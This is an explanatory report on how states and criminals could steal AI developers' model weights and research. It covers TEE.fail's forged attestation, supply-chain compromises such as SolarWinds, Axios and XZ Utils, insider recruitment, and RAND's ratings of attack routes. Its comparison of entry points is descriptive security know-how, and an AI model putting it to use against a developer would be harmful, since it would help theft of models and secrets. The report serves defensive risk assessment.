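This should stop a cloud administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, from reading the weights in memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, says the system was also designed on the assumption that attackers may tamper with the traffic between processor and GPU, or try to change the GPU's settings through the BMC. The system doesn't protect against flaws in the developer's own software inside the protected area, as NEAR AI found, or against someone unplugging the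 machine.

The protected virtual machine on the processor controls the GPU's settings, so the GPU's protection is only as good as the processor's.

#### TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix exploited that dependence in October 2025 with an attack they named TEE.fail. They placed a small circuit between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always scrambles the same data in the same place in the same way, so they could work out secrets by watching for repeats. These secrets included the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports.

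An attacker with one of those keys can use an unprotected machine to forge a report that passes the developer's check. The developer then sends that machine the decryption key for the model weights. The researchers extracted keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, and ran GPU jobs outside the protected area while still passing Nvidia's check.

The researchers' equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost under $1,000, partly because they bought some of it second-hand. They had to solder the circuit to the memory module, according to SecurityWeek. An Ars Technica report quoted in Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* says the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's core. Two similar attacks announced shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on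 the DDR5 memory that current servers use.

A remote thief can't do any of this, but a dishonest employee of the cloud company, or a government that can give the company orders, may have everything needed, since the company controls both the building and the software on the machines.

The makers don't regard this as a fault in their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside what its technology is designed to stop and that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) said the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies had published this limit beforehand, but it is still awkward for customers who bought confidential computing so that they wouldn't have to trust people with physical access to the servers.

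A developer that keeps its servers in its own guarded building is less exposed, because it can control who opens them. If it rents servers instead, it needs to know who can enter the room, which attestation can't show.

Restricting physical access isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, released in 2021. The attack extracts the secret from which each processor derives its attestation keys. Because that secret is fixed in the chip, an attacker who has it can also forge reports that show newer, repaired firmware. Even an owner who installs every update therefore has no way to prove that the machine is safe.

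## Which of these routes are foreign services known to have used?

Foreign intelligence services have used most of the routes described here, though usually against governments and other kinds of companies rather than AI developers. Accusations are more common than proof. For example, Bloomberg reported that China had put implants in Supermicro's servers, but nobody has produced an altered board. The credibility of a claim that a state was responsible therefore depends on who makes it and what evidence they have.

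### Five grades of attribution

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is strongest when it has been proven in court, because prosecutors have to show their evidence and the defence can challenge it. A government statement comes next. The government may have informants or intercepted messages, but it rarely publishes that evidence, so outsiders have to take its word. A company's attribution is weaker. The company usually publishes technical clues, such as malware or servers the attackers had used before, but other hackers can imitate these, and the company may sell protection against the group it names. Researchers' suspicions are weaker still, since they are often based on how skilful or patient the attackers were. In the remaining cases, the culprit is unknown.

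| Case | Route | Target | Culprit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (verdict in 2022) | Paid employee | Data on critics of Saudi Arabia | Ahmad Abouammo, for Saudi Arabia | Proved in court |
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee | Documents on AI clusters | Linwei Ding | Theft proved in court, but no state involvement |
| Remote workers | Planted hires | Hundreds of US companies | North Korea | Stated by a government; a helper pleaded guilty |
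| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered update | US agencies and companies | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Stated by governments |
| Axios, March 2026 | Hijacked open-source package | Anyone who installed it, including OpenAI | A North Korean group | Stated by companies |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Hijacked open-source package | Anyone who installed it | TeamPCP, a criminal group | Stated by companies |
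| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Contributor who became a maintainer | Linux servers | "Jia Tan" | Unknown; some researchers suspect a state |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Break-in to internal messaging | Discussions of AI design | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Unknown |
| OpenAI's meeting room, 2026 | Employee with a hidden recorder | Executives' meetings | Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies the charge | Stated by a government, not yet proved |

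The Twitter case is the only one in the table in which a court found that a technology company's employee had spied for a foreign state. Prosecutors said the employee, Abouammo, had passed on private information about Saudi Arabia's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Saudi Arabia wanted information about its critics rather than Twitter's technology, but an employee could sell training code in the same way.

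The table omits hardware because the best evidence fits none of the five grades. The public learned from leaked NSA and CIA documents that the NSA opened equipment in transit and that the CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion needs access to many machines, which makes it valuable to a spy. Around September 2019, hackers first got into Orion and tested whether they could add code to it, according to a timeline in the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. The US Congress's auditor, GAO (2022), dates the first breach to as early as January 2019.

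On February 20, 2020, the hackers inserted malware, later named Sunburst, while SolarWinds' build system was assembling the program. SolarWinds' programmers therefore saw nothing wrong in their source code, and the company signed the tampered version as genuine. The company sent out the infected updates between March and June.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, but that the hackers broke into fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims. On the other customers' machines, the Sunburst malware lay dormant for up to two weeks, reported back and then did little more.

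This restraint helped the hackers stay hidden. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, told SolarWinds about the malware on December 12, about nine months after the first infected updates. Outside researchers noticed the tampered TanStack packages in under half an hour, but that malware stole credentials from every machine it could. A service that wanted one AI developer's secrets could distribute a tampered package widely and leave almost everyone else alone, giving researchers much less to notice.

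In January 2021 the US government called the SolarWinds hack "likely of Russian origin", according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). On April 15 it named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with "high confidence", according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021). Britain agreed. The European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. Russian officials had disputed early reports of their involvement.

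### Axios, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the internet. Its most popular version line normally gets more than 100 million downloads a week. The attackers gained a route to those users by deceiving one person, the lead maintainer Jason Saayman.

The attackers started about two weeks before the attack, according to Windows Central. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, quotes Saayman's account. Somebody posing as a company's founder invited him to a real Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels full of LinkedIn posts and what he presumed were fake staff profiles. The attackers then arranged a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item,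 assuming it was related to the meeting software, and it gave the attackers remote control of his computer. They used this to get his npm credentials, as he explained in a post-mortem quoted by Openwall (2026).

The malicious versions of Axios were available for about three hours on March 31. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat researchers, explains that the attackers had added a dependency to the package. When npm installed it, a script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to remove its own traces. The backdoor contacted a server every 60 seconds for instructions, so the attackers could look through a victim's files before deciding what to do.

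Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that they say is motivated by money. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and its messages to the server contained the same unusual text. The attackers' server had also received a connection from a VPN machine the group had used before. CrowdStrike, another security company, also blamed a North Korean group, but only with moderate confidence, according to VPN Central's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise*. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, called the culprit "a suspected North Korean threat actor" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). He added that North Korean hackers have historically used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency.

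#### How it reached OpenAI

On March 31, the automated job that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. The job requested a version by a label that can later point to newer code, and it set no minimum age for new packages, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job also had access to the signing certificate, but OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the job's steps that the malware probably hadn't taken it. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property.

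If Google's attribution is right, hackers linked to a foreign state ran their code inside OpenAI, a leading AI developer. They may not have known or cared that they had reached it. Axios is so widely used that they were bound to reach many companies, and a group looking for cryptocurrency would have had better targets. But the backdoor would have been just as useful for spying. A researcher's laptop stays on for much longer than a build job runs, so the attackers would have had time to look around on one.

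### XZ Utils, 2021–24

Somebody also took over an open-source project, the compression tool XZ Utils, without stealing a credential. XZ Utils is part of most Linux systems, and in 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs the takeover from public emails and code.

On October 29, 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, followed by more over the next few months. In spring 2022, complaints about the project's slow pace began arriving under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, but the complaints continued. Many of the email addresses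 appeared nowhere else on the internet, so they probably belonged to fake identities created to pressure him.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. They did ordinary maintenance work for almost another year. In February 2024 they hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data, which people rarely review because it isn't readable code. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository.

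The backdoor affected the SSH login program on several popular versions of Linux. Whoever held the right key could run any command on an affected server without logging in. At an AI developer, the affected servers could have included the login machines of a training cluster.

Jia Tan then had to hurry, because on February 29 another programmer proposed an unrelated clean-up of Linux that would have broken the link between XZ and SSH. A few days later, testers began seeing errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a new version with a misleading explanation of the errors, and Debian, a major Linux distribution, received requests from unfamiliar accounts to adopt it. On March 28 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had been investigating why logins were about half a second slower than usual, reported the backdoor. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not the stable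 versions that most servers run.

No government has officially named a culprit. Cox's timeline can't prove that all the names belonged to the same person or organisation, as BTW Media points out. Fisher and O'Donnell-Welch, editors at a security publication, found plenty of speculation about Jia Tan's identity but no concrete answer.

The main reason to think a state was behind the backdoor is that Jia Tan spent almost 28 months on the project before adding it. On RAND's scale, only the highest grade of attacker runs operations that last for years. But the work may have taken only a few hours a week, which a criminal or even a determined individual could manage, and a secret way into many of the world's servers could have been sold for a lot of money. The case is therefore poor evidence about who uses this method, though it is good evidence that the method can work.

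### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star and based on accounts from two people familiar with the incident.

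OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at a meeting that April. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the theft a threat to national security. They did not tell the public or the FBI. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Fox Business that the company had fixed the underlying security problem (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*).

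OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it hasn't published them. "No known ties" only describes what the company had found, and the FBI might have recognised a server or a name that OpenAI didn't. A private individual could also have sold what they took. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI manager, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, and he says it was for leaking other information. The company disputes many of his claims about its work.

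The hacker needed access only to a discussion forum to take what RAND would call algorithmic insights. The public didn't hear about the theft for more than a year.

### Approaches to staff

Officials have warned technology companies about spies for several years. In 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made a rare public appearance at Stanford University to say that authoritarian governments were trying to steal their innovations, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*. But John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised smaller firms, told the news site Axios that some "just haven't thought about it at all" (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024).

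In June 2026 the same alliance warned that China was using LinkedIn and similar sites to recruit spies, and using AI to send large numbers of deceptive offers. China called this "entirely fabricated", according to Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts*. Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, has described approaches in which a consulting company that exists only online asks someone to write a harmless research paper, then gradually asks for confidential material, according to Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage*. These warnings apply to many industries, and neither source names an AI developer whose staff were recruited this way.

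In 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym and said she came from a town near his and shared his interest in climbing, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation. He turned down her dinner invitation, then met her again the next day near his hotel. Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team said suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year and that many involved AI staff. The summary doesn't explain how Google ruled out a coincidence or name the country it suspected. Reports may also have increased because companies had started telling employees to watch for such approaches.

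In another widely repeated story, a spy befriended an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground. Mint describes it as one of the scenarios OpenAI uses to train its staff, so it may not have happened.

#### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On October 13, 2026, US officials announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI. They allege he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Investigators reportedly found recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings on his computer, including one with representatives of a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty.

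Prosecutors said they had no evidence that Alfozan was acting for a foreign government. They charged him with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His nationality doesn't establish who the recordings were for, if he made them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the incident "shows the lengths that people will go to" to catch up with American AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). His remark went beyond the evidence, as an FBI official's had in Ding's case.

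### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, as far as reporting up to early December 2026 shows. Some people think one already has. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90% certain that spies had infiltrated the big AI companies. It gives no evidence for his figure, and a spy on the staff wouldn't necessarily have access to weights.

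States may have had little need to steal. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by asking the models huge numbers of questions, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This method needs no insider or supplier and is much less risky than a break-in. Researchers also publish many methods, and companies can hire people who know unpublished ones. Older models may not have been worth a major operation. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that the company's latest technology probably wouldn't be hugely harmful in someone else's hands.

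That argument has become weaker as models have improved. Copying a model through its answers also doesn't reveal the developer's training code or produce the original weights. If Chinese companies went to that much trouble to copy American models, someone in China would presumably want the originals.

Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation. On December 4, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to state-backed hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3, which is meant to stop criminals but not most operations by capable states. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems and that the company keeps some of its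 defences secret (Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026), so the reviews may underestimate its security. But US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Hackers who could do that would have a fair chance against a company that has added thousands of employees in a few years.

#### What victims keep quiet

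The other explanation for the lack of cases is that spies go undetected or their victims keep quiet. Holden Triplett, who used to run the FBI's offices in Russia and China, says both are common, according to World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*. He co-founded a security consultancy, so he benefits when companies worry about spies, but there are examples that support him. Between 1987 and 1989, France's foreign intelligence service placed moles in IBM and Texas Instruments to help the French computer maker Bull. The FBI and CIA eventually discovered the moles, who were dismissed, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*, a Romanian report of a CNN article. When a case ends in dismissal, there is no court record for outsiders to find.

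OpenAI's disclosures suggest that thefts of research are more likely to stay hidden than incidents that put customers at risk. The company reported the Axios and TanStack incidents within days, when millions of people needed to update their Mac apps. In 2023, when the hacker took research discussions but no customer data, OpenAI told only its staff and board. A company has to warn customers who are in danger, but it often has no comparable reason to announce that somebody has read its research. Spies also have more reason than criminals to hide a theft, because criminals advertise what they steal, while spies may want to keep using a stolen method.

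Secrecy can explain any missing case, however, so the lack of known cases isn't evidence that thefts have happened. The US government has also publicly accused Chinese companies of copying models, and it would have strong political reasons to announce a theft of weights, though it might keep quiet to protect its sources. Secrecy is a more convincing explanation for the lack of known thefts of algorithmic insights than of weights, which are harder to take unnoticed.

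### Buying what criminals have stolen

A foreign service could buy what others have already stolen from an AI developer. After the spring attacks on Axios, Trivy and LiteLLM, Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen credentials could be circulating. TeamPCP wanted $25,000 for what it said was Mistral's source code. That is 0.25% of the budget RAND assumes for a single OC4 operation, and the buyer wouldn't risk being caught inside Mistral's network.

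Intelligence services have bought stolen data in other fields. Germany's foreign intelligence service paid a former employee of LGT, a Liechtenstein bank group, several million euros for customer records, which German tax investigators used in 2008. Services have also paid hackers to steal data for them. In 2017 Karim Baratov, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in a US court to breaking into email accounts for officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. His lawyers said he hadn't known who his customers were.

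Neither case involved AI secrets. The reports about Mistral's code give a seller and an asking price but no buyer. An AI developer couldn't identify the buyer from its logs either, because the sale happens after the data has left. An investigator could correctly blame criminals for the theft and still not know whether a state had obtained the code.

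## Which parts of the pipeline are most exposed?

Spies and many of their victims keep quiet, so known cases can't show which routes into an AI developer are the most dangerous. RAND instead asked specialists what they thought attackers could do. Its 2024 study covered model weights, and its 2026 study covered algorithmic insights.

### What experts said about stealing weights

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six had national security jobs in government, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each one. It then showed the experts draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops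 to debate the results.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds another 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores that RAND gave the supply-chain and human routes:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure built into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
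| Deliberate tampering with AI-specific software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted hires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure on the whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation itself approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The table shows a big difference between criminals and states. A major criminal group (OC3) has a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding with tampered code, but at most a 20% chance with a planted hire. For a top-priority state operation (OC5), every route except vendors scores 5. Amateurs score 1 on every route in the table but do better with ordinary hacking, where RAND gave them a 3 for tricking staff and a 3 for using exposed credentials.

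For these percentages, RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A theft that takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed only about 34% of the time. RAND also asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with basic security, about SL1, so attacks on a careful AI developer should succeed less often.

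A low score can understate the risk, because it describes a single operation. Suppose an amateur has a 5% chance of succeeding with some method, which RAND would score as 1. If twenty amateurs try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

The scores also depend on whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk. Criminal groups may score 1 for planted hires partly because they have quicker ways to make money.

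In its 2024 table, RAND scores "services and equipment" as a single route that covers everything from chat software to AI chips. The table therefore can't show whether hardware is more exposed than software.

### What experts said about stealing insights

For a 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined which attackers could use each of 44 routes to a developer's insights. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending and another ten taking part remotely in their own time. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

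The experts thought even amateurs could tamper with the software supply chain, for example by poisoning an open-source AI component. They said the same about exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees and tricks played on staff. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes work mainly because the defenders' people and procedures fail, so the attacker needs little technical skill. The experts judged hardware tampering much harder for the two lowest grades of attacker, since it takes physical access, connections with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

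Human routes worried the participants most, especially employees who give secrets away by accident.

The workshop took place ten months before the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, so news coverage of open-source software that spring could not have influenced its participants.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full scores. But Appendix D is about how to divide secrets between teams, and the study's list of tables doesn't include a table of scores. Readers get the general findings but can't check, for example, how far vendors rank below planted hires.

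The two studies seem to disagree about whether amateurs could carry out these attacks. RAND's 2024 study gave amateurs a score of 1 for tampering with code, while the 2026 study calls software supply-chain attacks feasible for them. This may be partly because insights are easier to reach than weights. Malware on one researcher's laptop could find a valuable training method, but probably not a frontier model's weights.

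The scoring method may explain some of the difference too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers and converted the combined result to a five-point scale. Suppose 16 of 20 experts say an amateur could carry out an attack, but each gives any one attempt only a 10% chance of success. If the score follows the share of experts who said yes, the attack gets a 4. On the 2024 scale, the same experts with the same beliefs would give it a 1. A high score in the 2026 study may therefore mean that many experts agree an attack is possible, not that they think it is likely to work.

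### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are judgements by small groups, and different participants could have produced different ratings. Of the 20 participants in the 2026 study, three were listed as specialists in human intelligence, but only one in supply-chain attacks and one in AI research. Participants with a background in ordinary cybersecurity sometimes doubted that advanced physical protection was worth the money, while those with a background in intelligence mostly thought it essential against states.

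In the 2024 study, most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 routes, so some scores may be based on only a few opinions. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND overruled any expert who called an attack impossible for a category of attacker known to have carried it out.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on supply-chain and human routes. They also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. The scores in the table's right-hand columns are therefore the least certain, although they describe the attackers that AI developers have most reason to fear. The experts came to agree, however, that insiders are a significant source of risk.

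Neither study has data on how often attackers try each route or how often they fail. The public record can't fill that gap because it contains only attacks that somebody noticed and then revealed. Suppose AI developers suffer 20 attacks through software packages and 20 thefts by insiders in one year. The victims notice 18 of the package attacks and disclose 16, but they notice only four of the insider thefts and disclose one. Anyone who counted the public cases would think package attacks were 16 times as common as insider thefts.

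The real bias probably runs in the same direction, because noisy malware is hard to miss and a company that has lost only research can often stay silent. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and the experts may have had unusual cases in mind, but their account is consistent with that bias.

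The evidence is strongest for tampered packages, because the ratings and the cases agree. Criminals hijacked several widely used packages in 2026, which fits the rating of 4 that RAND gave them. The person who uploaded the fake torchtriton package in 2022 only had to find a name that nobody had registered, so some of these attacks seem within an amateur's reach.

RAND's low score for vendors is harder to reconcile with actual breaches. It rated the vendor route a 2 for criminal groups, yet intruders got into Mercor, Braintrust and Fireworks AI within about seven months. The score may be low partly because RAND rated vendors as a route to a developer's weights, which most vendors don't hold. The best-documented losses in these breaches were keys and customers' data, and a 2 looks too low for attackers who want those.

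The score for planted hires may also be too low if it measures how hard it is to get a job. One person in Arizona helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies. But most of those jobs probably gave no access to anything as valuable as a frontier model. A developer should also check the people who can read its weights more carefully than a company checks an ordinary remote programmer.

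The experts' concern about insiders goes further than the public evidence. Linwei Ding's case shows that an employee can copy documents for a year without getting caught, but not how many others have done the same.

### Four meanings of "exposed"

A part of the pipeline can be exposed because it is easy to enter, and RAND's scores come closest to measuring this. Cesarano and Monperrus's stand-in for an AI developer's software contains 11,508 packages, which offer many possible ways in, but the count doesn't measure how hard each one is to use.

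A part can also be exposed because an intruder can get from it to many other things, because nobody would notice an intruder there for a long time, or because a successful attack on it would do serious harm, even if such an attack is unlikely.

These can conflict. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, gave up reach to gain time when they left most of their possible victims alone.

#### Four entry points compared

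Suppose a well-funded group wants to steal the weights of one large AI developer and starts with no access. It could tamper with a popular software package, break into a data contractor, recruit a senior researcher or compromise a server's firmware. The table ranks these four routes, with 1 as the most exposed. The ranks are the author's judgement based on the cases and RAND's scores, not measurements.

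| Entry point | Ease of entry | Reach inside the developer | Time hidden | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular package | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Data contractor | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Senior researcher | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Server firmware | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

An open-source package is the easiest way in because the attacker can deceive a volunteer who has never worked for the AI developer. It also has the widest reach, since laptops, build machines and training clusters may all install it. But many outsiders install it too, and one of them may notice something odd within minutes. Even if nobody notices, the malware may land on machines that can't read any model weights.

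A data contractor is probably easier to break into than the developer. However, the intruder would get only what the developer sent the contractor or what the contractor's credentials give access to, which shouldn't include the model weights.

A senior researcher takes time to recruit and might report the approach, but one who agrees could do the most harm. They may have permission to open checkpoints, and they would know which one to take and how to run the model. Their ordinary work gives them good cover, although a transfer of several terabytes might still expose them.

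Firmware is the hardest of the four to access. An attacker needs to get into a protected management network or have help from someone who makes or handles the equipment. A firmware compromise ranks first for how long it can stay hidden, because it can survive a complete reinstallation of the server, and second for reach, because it may spread to other servers.

Some of these ranks could easily be wrong. A badly run contractor may be easier to compromise than a carefully maintained package. Someone as patient as "Jia Tan", who took over XZ Utils, might keep a tampered package hidden much longer than the criminals of 2026 did.

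Adding the ranks doesn't identify a single most exposed route, because the package, the researcher and the firmware tie at 9, while the contractor totals 13. The sum is also meaningful only if every column matters equally and every gap between ranks is the same size, and there is no reason to think either is true.

#### How the order changes with the goal

The order depends heavily on what the intruder wants. These orders are again the author's judgement, and they weigh all four kinds of exposure together:

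| What the intruder wants | Most exposed | Second | Third | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials to sell quickly | Package | Contractor | Researcher | Firmware |
| Training methods | Researcher | Package | Contractor | Firmware |
| Model weights | Researcher | Package | Firmware | Contractor |
| A hidden change to the model | Contractor | Researcher | Package | Firmware |
| To stop a training run | Firmware | Package | Researcher | Contractor |

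A thief who sells credentials needs them to work for only a few hours, so a malicious package that reaches many machines is ideal even if someone discovers the attack the same day. Recruiting a researcher to get the same credentials would take longer for no benefit.

A researcher is a much more valuable source on training methods than a contractor. A stolen repository may contain code from hundreds of failed experiments, and a researcher can say which methods worked. A contractor's marking schemes are also useful, but they cover only part of the training process.

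The researcher also ranks first for weights. Firmware gives more control over a machine than a package usually does, but it ranks third because it is much harder to reach.

The contractor is the route most exposed to secret changes to the model. The developer already expects training data from the contractor, so an altered example or marking scheme would arrive through the normal channel, though it would still have to get past the developer's filters and reviewers. A researcher could make a more precise change, but colleagues may review the code. Malicious firmware would struggle to make any useful change, because it processes a stream of numbers and can't easily identify which ones matter.

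Firmware is the best target only for an intruder who wants to stop a training run, because someone who controls it can switch servers off or damage them. A malicious package could also crash the run, but the developer could remove the package and restart from the last checkpoint. Power and cooling equipment might be a better target than any of the four, if Gladstone AI is right that an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a data centre.

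Which part of the pipeline is most exposed also depends on the intruder's resources. On the supply-chain and human routes that RAND rated, criminal groups score from 1 to 4, so their choice of route depends heavily on ease of entry. Top-priority state operations score a 4 or a 5 on all of them, so a state with that much money and skill can choose a route because it is quiet or leads to the best material. Tampered packages are therefore the part most exposed to everyday crime, while people with access are the part most exposed to a patient state that wants a developer's best work.

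### How secure are the developers now?

RAND assumed a victim with roughly SL1 security when it set its scores. Most outside estimates put the leading AI developers above that level, but those estimates are based on little evidence.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, compared what four companies had said about their security with what the blogger thought was true. All four had said their models might help people make biological weapons. Such a company has to stop dangerous people from stealing its model's weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards.

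| Company | What it claimed in 2025 | AI Lab Watch's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against some insiders | Adequate if true, but the exception is dubious |
| OpenAI | It had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible, but too low |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state | Very implausible |

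The blogger worked from public statements and called the figure for OpenAI a guess. The estimates are also more than a year old.

Anthropic's exception matters because it covers insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic added the exception shortly before it had to meet the standard. The post presumes that the company couldn't have met the old version, but offers no direct evidence. It also points out that many outsiders could hack an insider's account, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those outsiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company that leaves many of them out of its standard hasn't shown that it meets SL3 in full.

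*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the risks of models that companies use internally, says the security of frontier AI companies is now "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but doesn't explain how anyone assessed this.

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched a programme meant to limit who could use its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally revealed information about the model and exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. The essay treats these incidents as signs of a "low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with SL3. None was a reported theft of weights, though, and a company may protect its weights much better than its website.

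Anthropic has said that it allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data can leave its network. The essay counts these limits as progress towards SL4, which requires hardware to enforce them.

The reviews reported by the Financial Times in December 2026 also placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its systems is fair, but without such access, outsiders can't confirm that its security is better than the estimate. The reviews' agreement with the essay adds little evidence if both reflect the same opinions among a small group of specialists.

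The developers' security has improved from a low starting point. In 2022, Anthropic's security team was two people working part-time, according to one of them in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The title's claim is about whether security will be good enough in time, so it could be true even if the developers have reached SL3.

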